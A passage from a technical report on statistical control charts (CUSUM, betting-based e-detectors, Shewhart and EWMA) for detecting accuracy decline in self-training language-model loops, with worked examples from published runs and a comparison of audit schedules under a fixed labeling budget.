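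The 14 audits that set off the CUSUM are only weak evidence of a decline if the baseline error rate is unknown. The six healthy rounds had 63 errors in 600 outputs, and the eight bad rounds had 106 in 800. Fisher's test gives a probability of about 7% for a split at least this uneven, before any correction for having tried other splits. The same audits were enough for an alarm when the baseline was known to be 10%.

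### A floor with no assumptions about what happens above it

A chart with a fixed accuracy floor can limit false alarms even if the error rate changes and the audits are not independent, as long as the model's accuracy does not fall below the floor. This partly makes up for the chart's weakness at detecting small losses.

The method treats evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. Let τ be the error rate at the floor, and let the loss L be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. A bettor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each label by

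G = 1 + λ(L − τ),

where λ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1/τ and may depend only on earlier results. If the next output is wrong with probability p, given everything seen so far, the factor averages 1 + λ(p − τ). This is at most 1 whenever p is at most τ. The bettor therefore can't expect to profit, however p moves from one output to the next, and a large stake is evidence that the model has fallen below the floor.

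In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) multiply these factors from the start of monitoring and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 1/δ. The chance of a false alarm is then at most δ, even if monitoring never ends. But their bound on the detection delay grows with the time before the decline, because the bettor may have lost most of the stake by then. They reduce this problem by betting nothing while the average loss over a sliding window is below the floor.

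The test used an image classifier that had to flag unfamiliar images, while the share of such images rose in steps. A simple running average of the loss followed the true error rate closely but raised many false alarms. All the betting methods stayed within their false-alarm limit but were slower to respond. Multiplying the bets gave a better balance between speed and false alarms than adding them.

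Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, avoid the growing delay by restarting, as the CUSUM does. If Fₙ is the product of the factors from audit n, the statistic is

Uₙ = Fₙ × max(1, Uₙ₋₁), with U₀ = 0,

and an alarm at Uₙ ≥ A ensures an ARL of at least A. This rule also keeps within Cao's limit of m/A on the chance of a false alarm in the first m rounds.

In the running example, with τ = 10% and λ = 1/3, each error multiplies the stake by 1.3 and each correct output multiplies it by 0.967. These are the likelihood ratios of the earlier CUSUM, so the two charts differ only in their thresholds. A guaranteed ARL of 340 requires A = 340, or 5.83 on the logarithmic scale. If the error rate is constant and the audits are independent, about 3.9 on that scale is enough. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 13% takes about 13 audits with the higher threshold and about nine with the lower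 one.

Shin and colleagues recommend a variant that recovers some of this time. It follows the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead of the CUSUM:

Vₙ = Fₙ × (1 + Vₙ₋₁), with V₀ = 0.

V is never smaller than U and has the same guarantee at the same threshold. In the 14 example audits, U reaches only 72 by round 14, while V reaches 354 and raises an alarm in the same round as the calibrated CUSUM. Using real data, Shin and colleagues looked for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' point differences over eight basketball seasons, where injuries and form make a constant average implausible. V raised its alarm in March 2015, 11 months before U.

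They also simulated a rise from 50% to 60% in a stream of independent binary results, with a target ARL of 500. A CUSUM given both rates, with a threshold fitted by simulation, had a worst average delay of 91 observations, compared with 124 for a GLR chart. The V chart's delay was between these two, although it used the guaranteed threshold and assumed only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%.

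Most of the delay in a real loop would come from where the floor is set. The guarantee covers an error rate that moves around below τ, so τ has to leave room for that movement, and evidence builds up only from the part of the loss beyond τ. With A = 340 and the restarting chart U, detecting an error rate of 13% takes about 13 audits if τ is 10%, 28 if it is 11% and more than 100 if it is 12%. Larger losses are much easier to detect. With τ at 12%, an error rate of 16% takes about nine audits.

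The betting argument also works if τ changes during the run, as long as the team sets each value before the audit it applies to. A team could start with τ at 15% and lower it to 11% after a fresh audit confirms the gain. But if a lucky audit leads the team to set τ below the model's true error rate, the guarantee no longer applies, and the chart will eventually raise an alarm about a model that hasn't declined.

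### Wandering accuracy and repeated questions

Audit results can depend on one another because the model's true accuracy wanders from round to round or because people reuse the same audit questions, and these two problems need different remedies.

Suppose each checkpoint's true error rate varies independently around 10% with a standard deviation of one point. The standard deviation of an audit rises only from 3 to 3.16 errors, but by Siegmund's approximation the CUSUM's ARL falls from 338 to about 230. Slow variation is worse because bad rounds tend to cluster. If neighboring deviations have a correlation of 0.8 that fades geometrically with distance, they contribute nine times as much variance to a long sum, and the total variance is double what independent audits would give. Heinrichs accounts for this by estimating the long-run variance, which includes the covariances between rounds, but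 the estimate needs far more observations than a run of 20 audits provides. A betting chart doesn't need this estimate if the peaks in the error rate stay below τ.

Small correlations between individual labels can also make false alarms more frequent. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated the effect for a CUSUM that updates after every item, with a healthy error rate of 1%. A correlation of 0.10 between neighboring items cut the average time to a false alarm from about 29,200 items to 12,700. Correlation also makes an audit less reliable if its outputs come in related groups. With five answers to each of 20 prompts, a correlation of 0.10 within each group raises the variance by 40%, so drawing 100 separate prompts is safer.

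Reusing the same questions every round creates an error that never averages out. Suppose a healthy model answers the same 100 questions each round and keeps missing the same ones. Repeating the audit then adds no information about the model's general accuracy. If the set is one standard deviation harder than average (about one set in six is at least this hard), the model makes 13 errors in every audit instead of 10. A CUSUM with a baseline of 10% then gains 1.5 errors per round and raises a false alarm in round 8.

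The betting guarantee doesn't help in this case. It requires the chance of an error to stay below τ given all earlier results, but the model is very likely to miss a question again if it missed it last round.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions

Reusing questions becomes an advantage when a reference checkpoint answers them too. A hard set then lowers both checkpoints' scores, and most of its effect cancels out of the difference between them. Only questions that exactly one checkpoint answers correctly provide evidence about which is better.

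Suppose the reference gets 10% of questions wrong and the new checkpoint gets 13% wrong. On 5% of questions only the new checkpoint is wrong, and on 2% only the reference is. If both answer the same 100 questions, the three-point difference has a standard deviation of √(7 − 0.09), or 2.6 points. If each answers a separate set of 100 questions, the standard deviation is 4.5 points, and each set would need almost three times as many questions to bring it down to 2.6.

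Pairing helps less when the baseline is well measured. If people have to mark both sets of answers, 100 pairs require 200 labels, and the loss equals 1.1 standard deviations. Using all 200 labels on the new checkpoint, with a baseline known to be exactly 10%, would raise that to 1.3. Pairing is worthwhile when the baseline is uncertain, when the mix of questions changes between rounds, or when people have already marked the reference's answers.

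The reference should stay the same from round to round, because comparing each checkpoint with its predecessor would again make slow losses hard to detect. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) use a fixed reference to check AI agents that run statistical tests and are repeatedly updated. Before a proposed version can replace the current one, it and the reference both analyze newly simulated data. Even with fresh data, if each of 20 bad updates had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%, so the method gives later updates a smaller share of a fixed error allowance. In two examples with a target of 5%, the agents' rate of false findings reached 9.8% and 18.3% without validation and stayed at or below 4.5% with it. Simulated data cost little, but every fresh human audit has to come out of the labeling budget.

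### When the audit questions steer the loop

Reusing questions is also risky if the results influence what the loop does next. Keeping the checkpoint with the best audit score, or changing the filter after a bad score, gradually fits the loop to the peculiarities of the question set, even if nobody trains on the questions. The audit then overstates accuracy and can hide a decline.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, a method for systems that test many changes on one fixed set of questions. In each round, a program proposes up to K changes, and REUSE compares each changed version with the current system on the same questions. If the outcomes differ on M questions and the new version does better on n₊ of them, REUSE calculates the chance of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. It promotes a change only if this chance is extremely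 small. REUSE reports to the program which change, if any, it promoted, but never gives it a score.

This restriction makes the leak countable. Before round t, with p promotions so far, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories of decisions, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with a promotion. Within any one history, the proposals cannot depend on the questions in any other way, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE divides its total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise, giving each one

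α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹].

The probability that every promotion in the run is a real improvement is then at least 1 − α. This makes it safe for REUSE to compare each version with its predecessor. A rule that requires only no visible loss, rather than evidence of a gain, allows bio-creep.

In the experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a forest-cover classification program in each of 200 rounds. A separate set of 50,000 examples, which no method could use, measured the true effect of each promotion. The table gives results for 30 runs with a reused set of 2,000 examples. Accuracy is in percentage points.

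| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | True gain | Overstatement on the reused set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Paired test, 5% for each comparison | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Paired test, 5% shared equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Promoting the best score led to a false promotion almost one time in five, but an ordinary paired test removed nearly all of these errors. The equally shared test had none, even though it doesn't account for proposals that adapt to earlier results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adaptation alone causes many false promotions. REUSE gained more accuracy than the equally shared test, probably because it is more lenient early on. With α at 5% and half of each allowance going to the test, REUSE's limit in round 1 is 25 times that of the equally shared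 test. With 10,000 examples, the equally shared test nearly caught up, gaining 6.90 points to REUSE's 7.19.

REUSE becomes very strict in later rounds. In round 200, after three promotions, each comparison has an allowance of about 10⁻¹⁷. If the two versions disagree on 7% of questions, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect with 2,000 examples grows from about 2 points in round 1 to about 5 points in round 200. With 100 questions, the smallest detectable gain would be around 10 points even in round 1, so the method does not suit small human audits.

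The counting argument gives a better result for a chart that tests only for decline. If developers learn only whether the chart has raised an alarm, they can see just one history before the first alarm, which is no alarm in any round. Any other set of questions that raised no alarm would have led to the same checkpoints, so the audit set cannot have influenced the loop up to that point. The team has to keep the error counts from the developers, and it needs new questions once an alarm has changed what they do.

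## Gradual decline, sudden collapse and temporary dips

Even with a good baseline, the time to an alarm depends on how accuracy falls. Most of the delays calculated so far, and the proof that the CUSUM is optimal, assume that the error rate jumps in one round, for example from 10% to 13%, and stays there. Published self-training runs rarely follow this pattern. In some, accuracy declines over many rounds. In others, it collapses within a few training steps, dips and recovers, or only improves.

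### What published runs report

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made two copies of one language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes math problems and earns the most reward when the other, the Solver, gives its most common answer about half of the time. The Solver then trains on those problems, with its most common answer as the label. With the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on seven math benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues call this a collapse, but at this accuracy the 2.6-point loss is only half the standard deviation of the accuracy measured in an audit of 100 outputs. When one model played both roles, the score peaked at 47.3% after the first round, then lost 0.4, 1.4 and 1.7 points in the next three rounds.

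Longer runs show larger losses. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on six self-training methods, each run for 15 rounds on the same model using MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose, leveled off and then declined with all six. A loop without data selection peaked at 43.0% accuracy in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. The same pattern appeared with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and on a programming task.

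In *RemoteZero*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a loop that kept improving. Their model, Qwen3-VL-8B, searches aerial images for a region that suits a request, such as a site for housing earthquake victims. It draws a box around the region, and a frozen copy of the model from the previous round judges whether the region fits the request. Initial training with an outside judge brought accuracy on test images to 65.1%, and further rounds of self-training raised it to 71.3%. The training data also grew during these rounds, which may explain part of the gain. Accuracy might still have declined in a longer run, since the methods Wang and colleagues tested also improved at first and peaked between rounds 4 and 9.

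The amount of training in each round can determine whether a self-training loop is stable. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) started with a few recordings that people had labeled for emphasis or emotion. A speech synthesizer, Matcha-TTS, trained on these, labeled the remaining recordings, trained on the full set and then labeled the remaining recordings again. They tried 3, 10 and 50 passes through the data between labelings. They measured the emphasis labels with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when the model misses emphasized words or marks the wrong ones. With human labels for 1% of the data, 50 passes per round lowered the score from about 0.45 to 0.24. For emotion, 50 passes made the labels worse than the starting model's, regardless of how many human labels the loop began with. Ten passes gave the most consistent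 results on both tasks.

### When harder questions look like a weaker model

Some apparent declines come from harder questions. In R-Zero, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over three rounds, measured on 200 questions per round with GPT-4o's answers taken as the truth. But the Challenger's questions were also getting harder. The same Solver, saved after round 1, answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of those from round 3. Harder questions could explain much of the 16-point fall in label accuracy, though the comparison is rough because each label comes from a vote among ten answers.

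Auditing the current Solver on each round's new questions would have been misleading. Its measured accuracy would have fallen from 59% to 51.5% and then 50.5%, but on the same round 3 questions, the newest Solver scored 50.5% and the oldest 47%, so the model had, if anything, improved. With a baseline of 59% and audits of 100 outputs, the standardized CUSUM would reach 2.3 after the two declines. Two more audits at 50.5% would push it past the threshold of 4 and set off a false alarm.

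Other loops that write their own questions have the same problem. *J-Zero* (2026) describes test tasks that drift toward the limits of the model's ability. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to only 35% by the fifth round, which the paper attributes to harder questions. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that pseudo-labels for its pool of unlabeled questions became steadily more accurate over three rounds. To measure the model, a team should draw fresh audit questions from the same source every round, not from the loop's current output.

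Label accuracy is also a poor guide to when a model will start to decline. In a second check, with Gemini as the grader, the four-billion-parameter model's labels were 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% correct in successive rounds, yet its benchmark scores rose through the third round. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause of decline and suggest that training on self-made data also reduces diversity. Their two checks differ by 8 to 14 percentage points on the same rounds of the larger model, so changing the grader partway through a run could shift measured accuracy by more than the decline a chart is meant to catch.

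### Steady decline

When accuracy falls a little every round, evidence builds up slowly at first and then faster. Suppose the loss grows by β standard deviations of an audit per round, so the jth bad audit is on average βj standard deviations above the baseline. For normally distributed counts, a shift of d standard deviations adds d²/2 to the log-likelihood ratio on average. After t bad audits, the total is

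(β²/2) × (1² + 2² + … + t²) ≈ β²t³/6.

Setting this equal to a threshold h gives

t ≈ (6h/β²)^(1/3).

The number of audits needed to detect a gradual decline grows with the cube root of the threshold. This is a first-order estimate, because it ignores noise and assumes that the slope is known in advance.

In the running example, a loss of half a point per round is one sixth of a standard deviation. With h = 4, the formula gives 9.5 audits, so the alarm sounds in about the tenth round of the decline, when the model has lost five points. The CUSUM designed for a sudden rise to 13% takes about as long. If every audit finds exactly its expected number of errors, its sum stays at zero for three rounds and passes 4 in the tenth.

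| Loss per round | Audits needed, by the formula | Alarm from the existing CUSUM | Accuracy lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 15.1 | 16th bad round | 4 points |
| 0.5 points | 9.5 | 10th bad round | 5 points |
| 1 point | 6.0 | 6th bad round | 6 points |

Real counts scatter around their averages, so an alarm can come several rounds earlier or later. A slower decline takes longer to detect but does less damage before the alarm. Stricter limits on false alarms also delay detection less for a gradual decline than for a step. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by five audits after a step to 13%, but by only 1.6 audits when the model loses half a point per round.

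*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a general theory in which evidence accumulates along a curve g(t) instead of at a constant rate. As false alarms become rare, the shortest possible delay approaches the time at which g(t) reaches ln A, where A is the required average run length (ARL). A lasting step has g(t) = Dt, which gives Lorden's formula, while a linear decline gives a delay that grows as the cube root of ln A. Both results are only rough guides for short runs.

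They also describe a CUSUM that achieves this limit. Each audit's weight depends on when the decline is assumed to have begun, so the chart has to recalculate the evidence for every possible onset in a recent window, as the GLR does. If the slope is unknown, the chart also searches for the slope that fits best.

A decline may start even more gently than a straight line. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyzed a linear model that repeatedly retrains on its own predictions. Each retraining removes some of the noise left by the original labels, but it also erases some of what the model had learned correctly. In the simplest case they study, the error from this forgetting after t retrainings is proportional to

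(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))².

Here s measures how strongly the data vary in the direction that carries the signal, and τ is the ratio of parameters to training examples, minus one. If s is much larger than τ, this error at first grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. The total error falls and then rises because the benefit of removing noise outweighs the harm from forgetting only in early rounds.

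Their result concerns squared prediction error, not the share of wrong answers, but any smooth U-shaped curve is nearly flat at the bottom. If a model lost 0.05t² points after t rounds, it would be down five points by round 10, the same as the model that loses half a point per round. The evidence would grow with the fifth power of t, and detection would take about 11 audits, by which time the model would have lost almost six points.

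### Would a chart have caught the published declines?

The formula gives a rough answer for the six methods that Wang and colleagues ran. The accuracies in the next table come from their paper. The last two columns show a separate calculation for audits of 100 outputs, assuming h = 4 and a straight-line decline from the best round. Every row except the first shows a published self-training method.

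| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy in round 15 | Average loss per round | Bad audits needed | Audits after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% | 1.3 points | 7.1 | 11 |
| STaR | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% | 1.5 points | 6.4 | 6 |
| SPIN | 47.6% (7) | 37.4% | 1.3 points | 7.2 | 8 |
| AZR | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% | 1.1 points | 7.8 | 6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% | 0.7 points | 10.3 | 6 |
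| R-Diverse | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% | 0.6 points | 11.4 | 7 |

Only the bare loop and SPIN decline fast enough and long enough to make an alarm likely before the run ends. A plateau before the fall would leave even less evidence. These losses are larger than half a point per round, but they are harder to detect because audit noise is about five points when accuracy is nearly 50%, compared with three points at 90%.

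Wang and colleagues give exact accuracies for the bare loop in rounds 4, 8 and 15, which is enough to try the standardized CUSUM on its decline. The calculation below, which is not part of their study, uses round 4 as the baseline, fills in the missing rounds by linear interpolation and assumes that each audit of 100 outputs measures the model's true accuracy exactly.

| Round | Accuracy | CUSUM (threshold 4) |
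|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 41.8% | 0 |
| 6 | 40.6% | 0 |
| 7 | 39.5% | 0.21 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 0.66 |
| 9 | 36.9% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 35.6% | 2.38 |
| 11 | 34.3% | 3.64 |
| 12 | 32.9% | 5.17 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in round 12, after accuracy has fallen ten points but before it falls another four. The path accuracy takes between rounds 4 and 8 hardly affects the timing. If accuracy had dropped to 38.3% immediately in round 5, the alarm would come in round 11, and if it had stayed at 43% until round 7, the alarm would come in round 12. In one respect, the calculation makes the chart look better than it would in practice, because a real team would not know in round 5 that round 4 had been the peak.

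### Sudden collapse

A collapse is easy to detect. In the running example, a single audit of 100 with at least 24 errors pushes the CUSUM from zero past its threshold of 3.55, and one with 30 errors scores 0.296 × 30 − 3.39, or 5.5. If the true error rate jumped from 10% to 30%, the first bad audit would trigger the Shewhart chart 99% of the time, a CUSUM starting at zero 92% and an EWMA with λ = 0.1 starting at the baseline about 78%. Including earlier audits does not help detect a loss this large, and it puts the EWMA at a disadvantage.

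An audit at the end of a round comes too late to warn of a fall during the round. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained 3B and 7B Qwen-2.5 models to solve competitive programming problems. A program tested the code and set the rewards, so the models did not grade themselves. In one long run of the 7B model, the share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

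Lin's main experiments had ten rounds of 20 steps, each starting from the previous round's final checkpoint. With the larger model and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, the pass rate in an average round peaked at 34% but fell to 17% by the end. About 78% of the drop from peak to end typically came in a single training step, and Lin places the start of the collapse near step 17. The collapse had already happened by the time anyone could audit the checkpoint.

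A chart of these checkpoints may not show that anything is wrong. If accuracy rises and falls in a similar way every round, each audit compares one damaged checkpoint with another. The better model existed for only a few steps mid-round, so its accuracy never enters the chart. Using more labels per audit would give a more precise estimate of the damaged checkpoints' accuracy, but it wouldn't show how much accuracy the model lost during the round.

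Lin's figures probably overstate the typical fall. The peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy readings, so it is partly luck, and noise can also make most of a drop seem to happen in one step. Only about 2.6 rounds in each run of ten ended with a pass rate below 30% of their peak. Still, a decline from 81% to almost nothing is far too large to be noise.

Monitoring during the round worked better than reviewing it afterward. Lin tested a rule that started each round from the previous round's best checkpoint and stopped it three steps after the step where the previous round had peaked, with a minimum of eight steps. The larger model finished at 22.2% on average with the rule and 11.8% without it, though these averages come from only three and five runs. A system that reviewed each finished round, and could reject the result or shorten the next round, reached 13.8%, which is not clearly better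 than 11.8%. The review system did help the smaller model, raising its final accuracy from 4.9% to 9.5%.

GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, raised the larger model to 20.7%, but the average drop from peak to end within a round was still 16.5 points, compared with 17.6 for REINFORCE. Even combining GRPO with early stopping did not prevent every collapse. One run ended its ninth round at 33% to 34% and its tenth at zero. A control chart would have signaled that collapse immediately, but no rounds remained.

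Early stopping was practical because the code tests could score every training step automatically. Having humans audit 100 outputs at each of the 200 steps would take 20,000 labels instead of 1,000. Without a reliable automatic check, a team can shorten rounds or save checkpoints more often, so that less can go wrong between audits.

### Dips that recover

Some losses reverse without any repair. In R-Zero, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 39.2% after the second round, 37.0% after the third and 38.3% after the fourth. Lin saw much larger swings in an experiment with 50-step rounds, where the pass rate was 6% after the first round, 75% after the second and 22% after the third.

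Lin also reports the average pass rate at the end of each of the ten shorter rounds. The next table applies the standardized CUSUM to these averages, again as a separate calculation that assumes audits of 100 outputs and no sampling noise. One version uses the first round's 19% as its baseline throughout. The other restarts after round 5 with a baseline of 22%, the pass rate the model had by then held for two rounds.

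| Round | Average pass rate | CUSUM, baseline 19% | CUSUM, baseline 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0 | |
| 2 | 15% | 0.52 | |
| 3 | 11% | 2.06 | |
| 4 | 22% | 0.79 | |
| 5 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 15% | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 11% | 2.06 | 3.35 |
| 9 | 14% | 2.83 | 4.78 (alarm) |
| 10 | 15% | 3.35 | |

The first dip brings the sum halfway to the threshold, and the recovery returns it to zero by round 5. The second dip lasts longer but triggers an alarm only with the higher baseline. With the lower baseline, one or two more rounds at 15% would bring the sum close to its threshold or past it. Each pass rate is an average over five runs, which hides much of the variation within each run. For example, the run that collapsed under GRPO fell from 65% at the end of its seventh round to about half that at the end of its eighth.

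In theory, an alarm during a dip counts as a true alarm because it follows the onset of a real decline. But the theory also assumes that the decline lasts long enough for the chart to signal. With a dip, the chart may signal too late or never. Suppose the error rate in the running example rises to 13% for four rounds and then returns to 10%. The four bad audits add about 2 to the standardized CUSUM on average, and the sum then falls by only about 0.5 per healthy audit. An unlucky audit could therefore push it over the threshold after the model has recovered. Average detection delay means little for dips, and the chance of an alarm while the dip lasts is a more useful measure. In this example, that chance is at least one in six under the normal approximation.

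Such an alarm correctly warns a team about to release the current checkpoint, even if accuracy would recover in the next round. It is weaker evidence for ending the run, because accuracy may recover with further training. Lin's results suggest that this recovery is unreliable. When Lin restarted the long run from its step-100 checkpoint, which was already getting worse, the pass rate rose from 31% to 77% within 20 steps. A restart from step 150 began higher, at 41%, but ended at zero. Each restart was a single run.

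If a loop's accuracy often dips and recovers, the team should decide before the run how deep a dip it will accept and set the baseline below the lowest accuracy that dip would reach. Small lasting losses then take longer to detect, as with any fixed floor.

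## Auditing every round or every few rounds on the same budget

In the examples so far, people audit 100 outputs after every round. Over a 40-round run, that takes 4,000 labels. With the same number of labels, a team could audit 500 outputs after every fifth round. Each of these eight audits would be more precise, but nobody would check the model in between.

### Why the two schedules nearly tie

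A fair comparison requires both charts to have the same false alarm rate per round. The per-round CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 raises a false alarm about every 338 rounds, which means an 11% chance of a false alarm in 40 rounds. A chart that updates every fifth round has the same rate if its average run length (ARL) between false alarms is 338/5, or 67.6 audits.

In an audit of 500 outputs, the baseline error rate of 10% gives 50 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7. A rise to 13% adds 15 errors, or 2.236 standard deviations, so the reference value k is half of that, 1.118. Siegmund's approximation gives a threshold h of 1.144. In error counts, the chart adds up the errors above 57.5 per audit and raises an alarm when the total reaches 7.7, so 66 errors in a single audit trigger an alarm.

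Suppose the decline begins in the round right after a large audit. Siegmund's formula, with Δ = 1.118 and h′ = 2.310, gives

(0.006 + 5.166 − 1)/2.5 = 1.67 audits, or 8.3 rounds.

The per-round chart also takes 8.3 rounds. Auditing every five rounds with five times as many labels multiplies Δ by √5 and divides h′ by √5. The product Δh′ stays the same while Δ² grows fivefold, so the chart needs a fifth as many audits. Those audits are five rounds apart, so the total number of rounds is the same.

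Those 8.3 rounds break down differently under the two schedules. Large audits first test the changed model in the fifth bad round, and gathering the rest of the evidence takes another 3.3 rounds on average. Small audits first test it in the first bad round, but the rest of the evidence takes another 7.3 rounds.

Siegmund's formula is rough when detection takes only one or two audits. For a rise to 16% errors, it gives 0.64 large audits, which is impossible because no alarm can come before the first audit. Its error is smaller for the three-point loss. In a similar case that SAS tabulates, with k = 1, h = 1 and a shift of two standard deviations, the chart takes 1.78 audits and the formula gives 1.67. A numerical calculation for the running example gives 8.9 rounds with large audits and 8.4 with small ones. Using binomial counts adds about half a round to both.

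### Declines that begin between audits

A decline rarely begins right after a large audit. If it begins two rounds before the next one, all 500 labels in that audit come from the changed model, while the per-round schedule has used some of its labels on checkpoints from before the decline.

This matters most near the end of a run. If the error rate rises to 13% in round 38, the per-round chart has three audits left and about an 8% chance of an alarm by round 40. The single large audit in round 40 has a 49% chance. Even if the decline begins in round 36, so that both schedules spend 500 labels on the changed model, the chances are 30% and 49%. The large audits have a lower threshold for the same amount of evidence because eight audits give fewer opportunities for a false alarm than 40. (These figures use the normal approximation and assume that both charts are at zero when the decline begins.)

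Course notes from the University of São Paulo give a simple formula for the average time to an alarm on a chart without memory. If audits are h hours apart and each has the same chance of catching the change, called its power, the average time is

h/power − h/2.

h/2 is subtracted because a change that begins at a random moment occurs, on average, only half an interval before the next audit. In a self-training loop, a change can begin only at a new round, so with audits every five rounds the amount subtracted is two rounds instead of two and a half. The next table applies the same correction to the CUSUM and shows averages in rounds, counting the first bad round as one.

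| Error rate after onset | 100 labels every round | 500 every fifth round, onset just after an audit | 500 every fifth round, random onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| 13% | 8.4 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 16% | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 19% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

For a three-point loss with a random onset, large audits detect the decline about one and a half rounds sooner than per-round audits. The advantage is somewhat smaller in practice, because a per-round chart that has been running for a while often has a small positive sum when the decline begins. *Selection of the subgroup size and sampling interval* (1997) therefore makes separate recommendations for a CUSUM that has just started and one that has been running for some time.

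Large audits have a bigger advantage when accuracy falls gradually, because they take all their labels from the latest and worst checkpoint. If a model loses half a point per round, five small audits sample checkpoints with losses of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points, while one large audit in the fifth round of the decline samples only the checkpoint with the 2.5-point loss. Evidence grows with the square of the loss, so the large audit provides about 2.3 times as much evidence as the five small ones combined, using the same total of 500 labels.

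### What a collapse costs between audits

Auditing every round is much better at catching a collapse. If errors jump to 30%, a small audit almost always shows it in the same round, while the wait for a large audit can be one to five rounds.

Published self-training loops can collapse in a single round. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains language models to absorb knowledge from their context. In an extended test of four configurations, one scored 35.1% in its second round, 6.7% in its third and 11.0% in its fourth. The drop in round 3 is about six standard deviations of a 100-output audit, so almost any chart would have caught it in that round. If the team had audited only in rounds 5, 10 and so on, it would have trained the collapsed model for two more rounds before checking it.

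Each of those rounds also produces training data of lower quality. Restarting from a fresh model doesn't necessarily help. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026) restarts its model each round when training it to outline structures in medical images, but systematic errors persist in the pseudo-labels carried from one round to the next. Label quality still rose from 47.3% to 76.7% overlap with the true outlines in two rounds, then stopped improving, which the paper attributes to these errors.

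The five-round schedule can miss a brief, deep dip in accuracy. If errors jump to 30% for a single round, there is a four-in-five chance that no large audit falls in that round. But small audits rarely catch shallow dips either. If errors rise to 13% for four rounds, the chance of an alarm during the dip is about 39% with large audits and 19% with small ones, even though one such dip in five falls entirely between large audits.

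### The quality-control literature on sample size

Factories faced this choice before self-training existed. In *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*, Weiler (1952) derived a formula for the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection. For charts without memory, Weiler showed that large samples greatly reduce the inspection needed to detect small changes.

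In the running example, a Shewhart chart with its threshold set for one false alarm in 338 rounds takes 25 rounds to detect a rise in the error rate to 13% with 100 labels per round. With 500 labels every fifth round, it takes 9.5 rounds when the decline begins just after an audit, almost as fast as the CUSUM. Larger audits help because a Shewhart chart judges each audit separately and cannot combine evidence across them. A team that wants the simplest chart should therefore use large, less frequent audits.

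Charts with memory don't need large samples for this purpose. Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, compared single observations with larger, less frequent samples at a fixed number of observations per hour. They tested lasting shifts, temporary shifts and gradual drifts, and monitored both the mean and the standard deviation. Overall, they recommend taking one observation at a time and using CUSUM or EWMA charts. *Efficient Sampling Plans for Control Charts When Monitoring an Autocorrelated Process* (2006), a Virginia Tech dissertation, reached the same conclusion for the EWMA when neighboring observations are correlated.

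A single right-or-wrong label has a standard deviation of 30 points, ten times the loss in the running example, so it takes 100 labels to match one factory measurement with a shift of one standard deviation. Auditing 100 labels every round is like taking single measurements in a factory, and auditing 500 every fifth round is like taking samples of five. The factory results therefore favor auditing every round as an overall choice across many kinds of change, but they don't rule out a modest advantage for larger, less frequent audits when the loss is small.

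*A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000) is closer to an audit because it covers counts of defective items. It allows the defect rate to change between inspections or during one, and it too recommends relatively small samples. Its CUSUM charts also outperform the Shewhart chart for large changes, usually thought to be the Shewhart chart's strength.

Another drawback of combining rounds is that pooling data over time discards information, even though it can reduce noise (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*). One audit of 500 outputs from the latest checkpoint can't show whether accuracy fell in that round or four rounds earlier.

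### Duncan's economic design

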